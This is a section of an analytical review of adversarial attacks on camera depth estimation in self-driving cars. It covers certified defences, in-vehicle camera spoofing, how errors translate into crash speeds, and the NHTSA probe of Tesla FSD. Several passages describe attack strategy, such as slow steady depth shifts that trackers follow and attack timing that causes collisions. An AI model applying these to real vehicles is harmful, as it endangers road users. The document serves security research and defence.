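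### What a guarantee would cover

The depth defences above are supported only by test results, so a better attack could still defeat them. None comes with a certified guarantee, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can move a prediction outside a stated range.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain guarantees for classifiers, and a version of it works for distances. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and takes the median distance at every pixel. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and R the total size of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The median under attack must then stay between two percentiles of the noisy predictions for the unaltered image:

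lower percentile = Φ(−R / σ)

upper percentile = Φ(R / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If an attacker changes all 368,640 colour values by 0.002, R is about 1.2. With very strong noise (σ = 0.5, half the full brightness range), the limits are roughly the 1st and 99th percentiles of the noisy predictions. If those percentiles are 14 m and 29 m for a car at 20 m, the defence guarantees only that the car's predicted distance will lie between them.

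At a limit of 0.02, R is about 12 and the percentiles are practically 0 and 100, so the guarantee rules out almost no predictions. More noise would cover larger perturbations but hide more of the street. A patch that covers 0.6% of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 has an R of about 24, twice that of the full-image perturbation. A guarantee against patches would need to be based on the area they cover rather than the total size of the change.

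The stereo tests in the averaging paper include randomised smoothing as an ordinary defence, without calculating guaranteed bounds. At a limit of 0.005, it reduced the average disparity error from 64 to 11 pixels, compared with 18 for the paper's own method. At 0.02, it reduced the error only from 162 to 149 pixels.

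## From an altered image to a driving error

A false depth map is dangerous only when a vehicle acts on it. For a digital attack to cause a crash, the attacker must gain access to the images between the camera and the depth network and have the perturbation ready before the vehicle uses the image. The planner, the software that decides when to steer and brake, must then rely on the predicted depth without another sensor correcting the error in time.

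In 2020, Wong and colleagues thought their altered images would not lead to driving errors, because the attack was slow and did not transfer to other networks. They ruled out any harm outside research, but also concluded more cautiously that "we are safe for now", which allows for the possibility of faster attacks. Later work on other driving networks supports the second claim much better than the first.

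### Reaching the camera's images

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, studied the link between a car's camera and its driver-assistance software. They assume that the attacker has taken over another control unit on the car's internal Ethernet network, and that the images cross this network without cryptographic protection. The attacker needs neither physical access to the car nor access to the better-protected network that carries brake and steering commands.

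Researchers tested forged camera images on a Kia Niro fitted with a camera and a PC running experimental driver-assistance software. They replaced all or part of some frames with pictures of stop signs and red lights, which an object detector recognised. They used the detector's output as a proxy for the car's reaction, so the test shows that forged images can reach the software, but not that a production car would stop.

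Peri and Wool also assume that the attacker can reuse the previous frame but cannot alter the current one in time. This rules out the attack of Wong and colleagues as they ran it, because it starts from the current image and takes too long to compute. Using the previous frame instead would matter little by itself, since at 50 km/h and 30 frames per second the car moves only 46 cm between frames.

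Other work assumes even more access. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, assume the attacker has the live camera feed and the source code of the driving software. To show that the feed is reachable, they cite a 2018 demonstration in which the security firm Argus took over the unencrypted traffic of an automotive camera. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, assume the attacker already has the network's weights and can change data inside the vehicle's software. These studies show what an attacker could do with such access, but they don't measure how hard it is to get.

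An attacker can also disturb the images without entering the network. Electromagnetic signals near a camera's circuits can make it lose rows of pixels, leaving strips of false colour across the picture. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, simulated such strips on 10,000 driving images. In clear weather, 13 to 20 strips reduced one model's score for detecting traffic objects from 0.80 to 0.29, but its score for marking the drivable road fell only from 0.91 to 0.79. The researchers did not test depth estimation. Strips are far too coarse to reproduce a computed perturbation, which needs control over individual colour values, so this method might spoil a depth map but could hardly produce one the attacker had chosen.

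An attacker with full access to the camera stream, however, has less need for a depth perturbation. They could replace whole frames with an old recording of an empty road, without knowing anything about the depth network. The advantage of a perturbation is that the picture still shows the real street, with normal motion. Some of the checks that Peri and Wool tested detect unusual colours or motion, and a change of five brightness steps would barely affect either. Their checks caught simple forgeries, but a slightly more careful attacker could evade them.

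Peri and Wool's stronger defence changes the width of every frame at random, so inserted material no longer fits. The best attack against it kept a stop sign in view for 0.2 seconds, with a success rate of 0.2%, while stopping a car takes about 2.5 seconds. A depth perturbation prepared for the wrong width would probably be misaligned too, but they tested the defence only against forged signs.

### Computing the change in time

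The attack by Wong and colleagues takes 12 seconds, which is 120 times too slow for a camera that takes 10 frames per second and 360 times too slow for one that takes 30. At 22 milliseconds per step, an attacker could fit four steps between frames at 10 frames per second, but only one at 30.

Some attacks need fewer than 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues pushed objects tens of metres away in 20 steps, though with a larger perturbation limit and different networks. If each step also took 22 milliseconds, the attack would take 0.44 seconds. Hardware would need to be about 4.4 times as fast as the 2016 graphics card to keep up with 10 frames per second, and about 13 times as fast to keep up with 30.

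An attacker can avoid the repeated steps by training a generator network to produce the perturbation directly from the image, so the slow optimisation happens only once, during training. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) did this in *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* for simulated vehicles that follow a target using the object detector YOLOv5. The generator adds false detections and suppresses real ones, and another trained component chooses where the false ones should appear. For comparison, they ran a step-by-step attack, which took about one second per image for 20 steps.

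The table shows how often the vehicle collided in 50 simulated runs per method. The last column covers four versions of the generator attack, two of which attack only at selected times.

| Task | No attack | Step-by-step attack | Generator attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flying to a car | 0% | 0% | 0–76% |
| Driving among cars and trucks | 0% | 0% | 8–36% |
| Following one car | 0% | 30% | 52–76% |
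| Following a car in traffic | 6% | 4% | 2–30% |

In the first three tasks, the generator attacks did better even though Yoon and colleagues let the step-by-step attack change the image much more. The collision rates only loosely measure success, because in three of the four tasks the researchers rewarded the attacker for increasing the vehicle's distance from its target, not for causing a crash. They also crashed a small indoor drone after ten minutes of training, with the attack running on a desktop computer.

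This attack targeted object detection rather than depth. Mathew and colleagues had already trained generators against depth networks, but only to degrade the predictions. To place a car at a chosen distance, a generator would also have to take the target depth map or an object mask as input and still meet the target on images it had never seen, so the method's precision is more uncertain than its speed.

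Nguyen and colleagues measured how much such computation slows image processing on a small robot vehicle with a 30-frame-per-second camera. The vehicle's network predicts a steering point on the road, not depth. A one-step attack lowered the frame rate by 21%, and a ten-step attack, applied to every third frame, lowered it by 68.5%. If the robot normally processed all 30 frames, it processed about 24 and 9 per second under these attacks. The attack ran on the vehicle's own computer, so it competed with the steering network for computing time. A separate computer would avoid this, but the attacker would have to get it into the vehicle.

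The steering errors are harder to interpret. On the paper's scale, the average deviation was 0.02 without an attack, 0.27 with a one-step attack and 0.42 with a ten-step attack. The stated limit on the perturbation is 1 in the network's normalised units, or about 57 brightness levels, which is 11 times the largest limit used by Wong and colleagues. In the ten-step attack, each value starts at a random point within this limit and can then move by at most 0.1. Much of the perturbation is therefore random noise, and plain noise caused a deviation of 0.20 in another of the paper's tests. Nguyen and colleagues drove at 1 to 2 m/s and did not measure collisions or how far the vehicle strayed from its path.

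Slow computation thus protects vehicles from the procedure that Wong and colleagues used, but not from digital attacks in general. They also argue that attacks transfer poorly between models, but this does not protect a vehicle that uses a publicly available model.

### What a wrong distance does to braking

Suppose that a car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards a stationary obstacle. Its software takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

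speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 6.9 + 16.1 = 23.0 m

The software therefore starts to respond when the predicted distance falls to 23.0 m. If an attack makes all distances read 10% too long, the obstacle is really 23.0 / 1.1 = 20.9 m away at that moment. The car covers 6.9 m before it brakes, which leaves 14.0 m for a stop that needs 16.1 m. It hits the obstacle at

√(13.9² − 2 × 6 × 14.0) ≈ 5.0 m/s

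or about 18 km/h. The same calculation for other errors gives:

| Predicted distance | True distance when the car starts to respond | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23.0 m | Car stops in time |
| 5% too long | 21.9 m | 13 km/h |
| 10% too long | 20.9 m | 18 km/h |
| 30% too long | 17.7 m | 29 km/h |
| 45% too long | 15.9 m | 33 km/h |
| Four times too long | 5.8 m | 50 km/h |

The 45% error is the largest whole-scene shift that Wong and colleagues report. In the last row, an obstacle at 20 m is predicted to be at 80 m, as in the strongest object attacks of Zhang and colleagues. The car starts to respond at 5.8 m but travels 6.9 m during the delay, so it hits the obstacle before braking. Any error above a factor of 3.3 has the same result. For this to happen, the attack must last about 1.2 seconds (12 frames at 10 frames per second, or 35 at 30), from the point where the car should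 have responded until it can no longer brake before impact.

These figures are pessimistic for small errors, because a planner that aims to stop 2.3 m short of the obstacle has enough margin for the whole 10% error. It would need some margin like this anyway for the network's ordinary errors, although those partly cancel out, unlike the attack's.

The example also fixes the braking at 6 m/s². A planner can instead keep recalculating the braking it needs from the current speed and the predicted distance. With a constant 10% error, the car always brakes slightly too gently, but the error in metres shrinks as it approaches, from 2 m at 20 m to 10 cm at 1 m. If the car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and responds without further delay, it brakes harder and harder and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 km/h. Recalculating does not help against the fourfold error, because the car is too close by the time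 the planner first reacts.

The percentage error from a real attack would vary with distance. In the scaling attacks of Wong and colleagues, the largest deviations from the target occurred at around 10 m. With the same delay and braking, a car at 30 km/h needs 10.0 m to stop, so at that speed the attack would be least precise around the distance where the braking decision is made.

Errors in the other direction make the car brake too early. If everything appears 45% nearer, the software responds to the obstacle at 41.9 m instead of 23.0 m. The car stops safely, but a driver close behind may not expect it to brake.

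### When a scale error cancels

Software can also use the time to collision to decide when to brake. This is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so the effect of a scale error depends on how the software obtains that speed.

If the software uses depth alone, it gets the closing speed from the change in predicted distance between frames. Let D₁ and D₂ be the true distances in two frames, Δt the time between them, and s a constant scale error. Then

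time to collision = s × D₂ / ((s × D₁ − s × D₂) / Δt) = D₂ × Δt / (D₁ − D₂)

The factor s cancels in the time to collision because it scales both the distance and the closing speed. At 50 km/h, an obstacle that is 21.4 m away in one frame is 20.0 m away a tenth of a second later, which gives a time to collision of 1.44 seconds. If all distances are 10% too long, the software estimates 23.5 m and 22.0 m. The estimated closing speed is then also 10% too high, so the result is still 1.44 seconds.

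If the software divides the predicted distance by the speed measured at the wheels, the error remains:

time to collision = s × D₂ / wheel speed = 22.0 / 13.9 = 1.58 seconds

The stopping distance of 23.0 m corresponds to 1.66 seconds at this speed. A car that brakes when the depth-only figure falls to 1.66 seconds would brake at the right moment despite the attack, while a car that uses wheel speed would again start braking at 20.9 m. Software that calculates both figures could detect the mismatch, although wheel speed equals closing speed only for stationary obstacles.

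The depth-only figure is unaffected only if the error is constant. If the attack begins between the two frames and makes only the second distance 10% too long, the software reads 21.4 m and then 22.0 m, so the obstacle seems to be moving away. An attacker who gradually increases the error could make an obstacle appear to stay 20 m away while the car approaches it. With a maximum shift of 45%, this would work for about 0.45 seconds, until the true distance is 13.8 m.

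Small variations also matter, because the closing speed is calculated from the difference between two nearly equal distances. If each prediction misses its target by 0.5%, about the average error that Wong and colleagues achieved at their largest limit, the two errors can add up to about 22 cm. The apparent change in distance between frames is only 1.5 m, so the closing speed can be wrong by about 14%. Averaging over more frames would reduce this error but delay the response.

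If the attack removes the obstacle from the depth map, the error does not cancel out, and the software calculates the time to reach the road or wall behind the obstacle instead.

### Trackers and other sensors

Driving software usually follows each object across frames with a tracker, which predicts where the object should be next and combines this prediction with the new measurement. A jump from 20 m to 80 m within a tenth of a second implies a speed of 600 m/s, which a tracker can reject as a faulty reading. A steady 10% error contains no such jump. Common trackers also assume that measurement errors average out to zero, so they correct random noise but follow errors that always point in the same direction. Jha and colleagues exploit this weakness in object tracking. Against a vehicle with a tracker, a small, steady shift may therefore succeed where a large, sudden one fails.

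Other sensors can contradict the camera, and the car's response then depends on how its software settles the disagreement. Peri and Wool argue that extra sensors would not stop their attack, because many systems put safety first and respond to a confident detection from any one sensor. This rule helps an attacker who wants the car to brake for something that isn't there, but it hinders one who wants to hide a pedestrian, because a single lidar detection would be enough to stop the car.

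For these reasons, an attack that fools one network does not necessarily cause a driving error. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the complete driving system. An attack that changes a depth map could fail in the same way.

### Attacks on complete driving software

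Jha and colleagues tested their attack, RoboTack, on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The simulated car had two cameras and a lidar, and usually travelled at 45 km/h. RoboTack targets object detection and tracking, not depth estimation. It alters the camera images so that Apollo loses track of an object or misjudges its sideways movement. To time the attack, it uses a small neural network that predicts how much room the car would have left afterwards.

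The next table shows the results for a car ahead in the same lane and for a pedestrian crossing the road. For the last column, Jha and colleagues ran the same kind of attack but started it at random moments.

| False impression | Frames attacked (median) | Emergency braking | "Accidents" | "Accidents" with random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears | 48 | 53.5% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Car ahead leaves the lane | 65 | 37.3% | 17.3% | 2.8% |
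| Pedestrian disappears | 14 | 94.4% | 82.6% | 10.4% |
| Pedestrian leaves the lane | 32 | 97.8% | 84.1% | 3.5% |

In total, RoboTack caused "accidents" in 299 of 568 runs, or 52.6%, compared with 5.1% for random timing. Because the simulator halts when objects come closer than 4 m, Jha and colleagues count an accident whenever the free distance ahead exceeds the car's stopping distance by less than 4 m. Some of these cases might have ended without contact. Their summary gives a success rate of 31.7% for attacks on vehicles, which is the figure for the better of the two methods. Across both methods, these attacks succeeded in 64 of 286 runs, or 22%.

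Timing mattered more than any other factor tested. Fourteen frames last 0.9 seconds at the cameras' 15 frames per second, which is close to the 1.2 seconds in the braking example. At most moments of a drive, an error that short does no harm, because no obstacle is near or the car has time to recover. To cause a collision, an attacker therefore has to follow the traffic and produce the error at the right moment.

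The lidar helped but did not prevent these outcomes. It detected vehicles at greater distances than pedestrians, so the attack needed more frames for vehicles and succeeded less often against them. With pedestrians, the camera and the lidar gave conflicting results at longer range, and Apollo waited before confirming a pedestrian. The simulation did not include radar.

The runs are better evidence of how a misplaced object affects driving than of whether the attack can run in real time. Jha and colleagues carried out parts of the attack by fault injection (introducing chosen errors into running software), and they do not report how long it takes to compute one altered image. Yoon and colleagues describe the method as too slow for a moving vehicle because it repeats its optimisation for every image.

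Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, come closer to an attack on depth. They designed a printed texture for a whole vehicle that blends it into the background of the depth map. The networks they targeted estimate depth from two cameras, not one. Because the texture is printed in advance, the attack does not need the first two links of the chain.

In simulation, the networks predicted a depth clearly different from the background for 57–79% of the pixels on a car with an ordinary surface, depending on the network. With the texture, this fell to 6–8%. Zhao and colleagues then passed the results to Apollo's planner. The table gives the share of runs in which the following car hit the textured one.

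| Surface of the car ahead | Collision rate across five stereo networks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% |
| Random pattern | 0% |
| Two earlier stereo attacks | 4–17% |
| Texture by Zhao and colleagues | 62–76% |

The random pattern served as a control and showed that strange paint alone did not cause the collisions. With the ordinary surface, the following car slowed down and changed lanes, but with the texture it kept its speed and lane until it hit the car ahead. The paper's main text does not give the number of runs, so the precision of the rates is unclear. The planner received perception results after fusion, but the main text does not specify which other sensors contributed or how much weight they had. A planner that relied on an independent lidar might have avoided the car. The physical test used a 1:30 scale model and measured only the depth maps, so all the collisions are simulated.

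The result shows that a planner can fail when an object blends into a false depth map, which RoboTack could not show. It does not show how often this would happen with one camera. Single-camera networks may be easier to attack because they lack the constraint that both views must agree, but a planner may also have to rely on them less because their ordinary errors are larger.

A direct test would connect a single-camera depth network to a planner and let the car's movements determine the next image. It would compare a steady shift in predicted distance, a gradual shift and a removed obstacle with random noise of the same strength, and repeat each run with and without lidar. It would also have to account for the time the attacker needs to compute each perturbation, by delaying the altered image or limiting the number of steps. The main results should be the speed at impact and the number of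 collisions, because a 10% error and a fourfold error can both cause a collision, but at very different speeds.

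## What vehicles in use show

Among production cars, Teslas come closest to the camera-only setting of the depth experiments. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating crashes of these cars in glare, fog and airborne dust. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current phase of the investigation, states that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras". According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, other makers commonly fit radar as well, for functions such as adaptive cruise control.

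A car that relies on cameras must infer distance from images, but it can do this without a depth map. The agency's summaries of the investigation do not mention a depth map.

### Depth maps, occupancy grids and end-to-end driving

Tesla has described several designs over the years. In 2021, as Tesla began to drop radar, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, explained in a conference talk how camera networks had learned to predict the distance and speed of other vehicles. That year, a hacker known as "green" published images that appeared to show a dense depth map from a Tesla's software. The images suggest that the car computed depth for every pixel, but they don't show whether its planner used the result. A white-box attack would also require the network's weights, which the images don't provide. An attacker without the weights could try a black-box search if they could feed images to the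 software and read its depth maps.

In 2022 Tesla presented an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts whether each one is occupied, using current and earlier frames from several cameras. A grid covering 100 × 100 m to a height of 6 m, with cells half a metre on each side, would have 480,000 cells, and a standing pedestrian would fill about four of them.

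To remove the pedestrian from the grid, an attacker only has to push about four probabilities below the threshold at which the software treats a cell as filled. If the threshold is 0.5, overshooting to 0.1 works as well as stopping at 0.4, whereas overshooting does harm the depth attacks of Wong and colleagues. But the attacker may also have to overcome evidence from other cameras and earlier frames. The depth experiments do not show whether the threshold helps the attacker more than this extra evidence hinders him.

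Tesla's 2024 release notes for FSD version 12 describe a single end-to-end network that turns video into driving decisions on city streets. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) describes the planned version 15 as a much bigger network with tighter coupling between prediction and control. An end-to-end network may still compute depth or occupancy internally, but an attacker can ignore both and target the driving path directly. This may be easier, since a path is a short list of numbers and the attacker doesn't need a believable false scene. A perturbation computed against a separate depth network would first have to transfer to the driving network, and targeted perturbations rarely transferred even between similar depth networks.

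### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one pedestrian died and one person was injured. The table lists the main dates from the agency's documents.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its report of the fatal crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to the software that detects poor visibility |
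| 17 October 2024 | The agency opens a preliminary evaluation after four crash reports |
| 18 March 2026 | The agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | The agency sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | The agency extends the deadline for eight of them |

An engineering analysis can end with no defect found, or lead to a recall, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

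The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that this system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. A warning that late is of little use, because a driver who needs two seconds to take over at 50 km/h travels 28 m before starting to brake.

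The agency's finding most relevant to depth attacks is that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" in "additional crashes" that came to light through Tesla's responses. The agency does not say how many there were. News reports sometimes apply the finding to the whole investigation, but it probably doesn't apply to all nine crashes, since the fatal one involved a pedestrian. The finding also doesn't show that FSD misjudged a distance, because the same crash could result from a detector missing a car, a tracker dropping it or a depth network placing it too far away.

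The nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate, which would also require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

### What the regulator has asked for

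In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for measurements that would reveal much more about how its cameras judge distance. Tesla must report the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It must also report how often the software that detects poor visibility raises false alarms and how often it misses a real problem. The agency also asks about updates that reduced needless braking in poor visibility. Requiring stronger evidence before braking reduces needless stops but may also cause the software to miss more real obstacles, so the agency asks about both effects.

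Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says the document almost certainly analyzes cases that radar catches and cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title. NHTSA, which has the document, more cautiously describes it as relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

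Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those for the radar document and detailed crash data, but not for the requests about detection distance. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still describes the investigation in the present tense.

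The public may never see the most useful answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of an earlier response secret permanently, saying competitors could use them to improve their own technology. Land Line counted 55 documents on the investigation's page, and nearly all were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

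### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla calls FSD a partial automation system, and drivers have to supervise it. NHTSA has asked the company to justify examples of its broader public claims, including a post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in a post quoted by Jalopnik that radar made the system worse because vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages to Electrek, he conceded that vision combined with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek disputes this and points to high-resolution radars that were already available.

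Musk's argument depends on how the software combines the two sensors. Suppose the camera's distance estimates have a typical error of 2 m and the radar's have one of 5 m, and the errors are unrelated. A plain average of the two has a typical error of

√(2² + 5²) / 2 ≈ 2.7 m

which is worse than the camera alone. If the software instead weights each sensor by the inverse of its squared error, the result is

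√(2² × 5² / (2² + 5²)) ≈ 1.9 m

so even a poor radar helps slightly. Real radar errors are less tidy, because an older radar may mistake a bridge for a stopped car. But in glare or fog the camera's error grows, and the radar should then get more weight. A sensor that adds little on a clear day can therefore still be valuable in the conditions under investigation.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update to degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the detection update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the detection system.

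Tesla's broader safety argument rests on crash rates. Teslarati reports the company's figures for major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag deployed:

| Driving | Distance per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 5.1–5.7 million miles |
| Tesla driven manually with active safety features | about 2.1 million miles |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | about 699,000 miles |

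The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer than the one with the US average, because the cars are similar. But it still measures FSD and its supervising driver together, and drivers choose when to switch FSD on. It also provides little information about rare conditions, so Tesla's averages could be accurate even if the visibility defect is real. If glare and fog made up 1% of the distance driven and the crash rate in those conditions were ten times as high, the overall rate would rise by only 9%.

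### Why these failures are not attacks

None of these documents attributes a crash to deliberate manipulation. The crashes are natural failures. They are evidence of the harm that can result when a system misses a person or vehicle, but not of how likely an attack is.

The two kinds of failure also affect an image differently. Fog mixes light from the scene with scattered light:

brightness in image = t × brightness of surface + (1 − t) × brightness of fog

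where t is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera. Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 120, on the 0-to-255 scale. In fog with a brightness of 200 and t = 0.1, they become 184 and 192. The contrast falls from 80 steps to 8, and the camera's own noise can hide much of what remains.

A digital perturbation at the 0.02 limit changes each value by about 5 steps, so in clear air the contrast between car and road stays at 70 or more. The car remains easy to see, but the network's output is wrong. Software that looks for glare or lost contrast would probably detect the fog and miss the attack. Better exposure in glare would not help against a printed patch, because the camera already records the patch correctly. An independent radar could help against both fog and attacks.

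The investigation is also poorly suited to finding attacks. NHTSA limits it to crashes in reduced visibility, so it would exclude an attack on a clear day. The agency asks for video, event recorder data and logs from the car's internal network, which might reveal a patch or an intruder. A faint digital perturbation would be harder to find. Video compression could remove it, and a recorder that stores images before they are tampered with would contain only clean ones. Even basic facts can be uncertain after a crash. In the October crash, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, and Digital Trends reports that the main evidence that FSD was active was the driver's statement.

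Researchers have used physical changes to roads and signs to mislead camera systems in production cars during tests. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put small stickers on the road that made a Tesla detect a lane that did not exist. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee altered a speed limit sign with tape, and the camera system in an older Tesla read 35 mph as 85. These tests targeted lane and sign recognition, so they do not show that anyone has used a physical change to alter a car's depth estimate on a public road.

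### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, the international regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, reduce them and test whether their measures work. In the European Union, it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Its list of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a sensor at the gearbox. The listed countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access.

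The regulation fits an attacker who breaks into the car's network and alters camera images, as researchers have done on a test vehicle with forged images. It fits a printed patch less well, because an attacker can put the patch on another car without access to the target vehicle. A manufacturer could still include patches in its risk assessment, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a standard test with adversarial images.

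Makers also have to monitor their vehicles for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Those reports could become a better record of attacks than crash investigations if makers can recognise a manipulated image and authorities publish what they learn.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Makers who follow it set safety requirements for each AI component, choose suitable training and test data, support their safety claims with evidence and keep monitoring the component in use. For a depth network, this would cover the risk of missing a pedestrian in fog. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under a separate vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a maker's safety and security engineers need to work together when a perturbation exploits an ordinary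 weakness of the network.

The United States does not apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect in cars already on the road.
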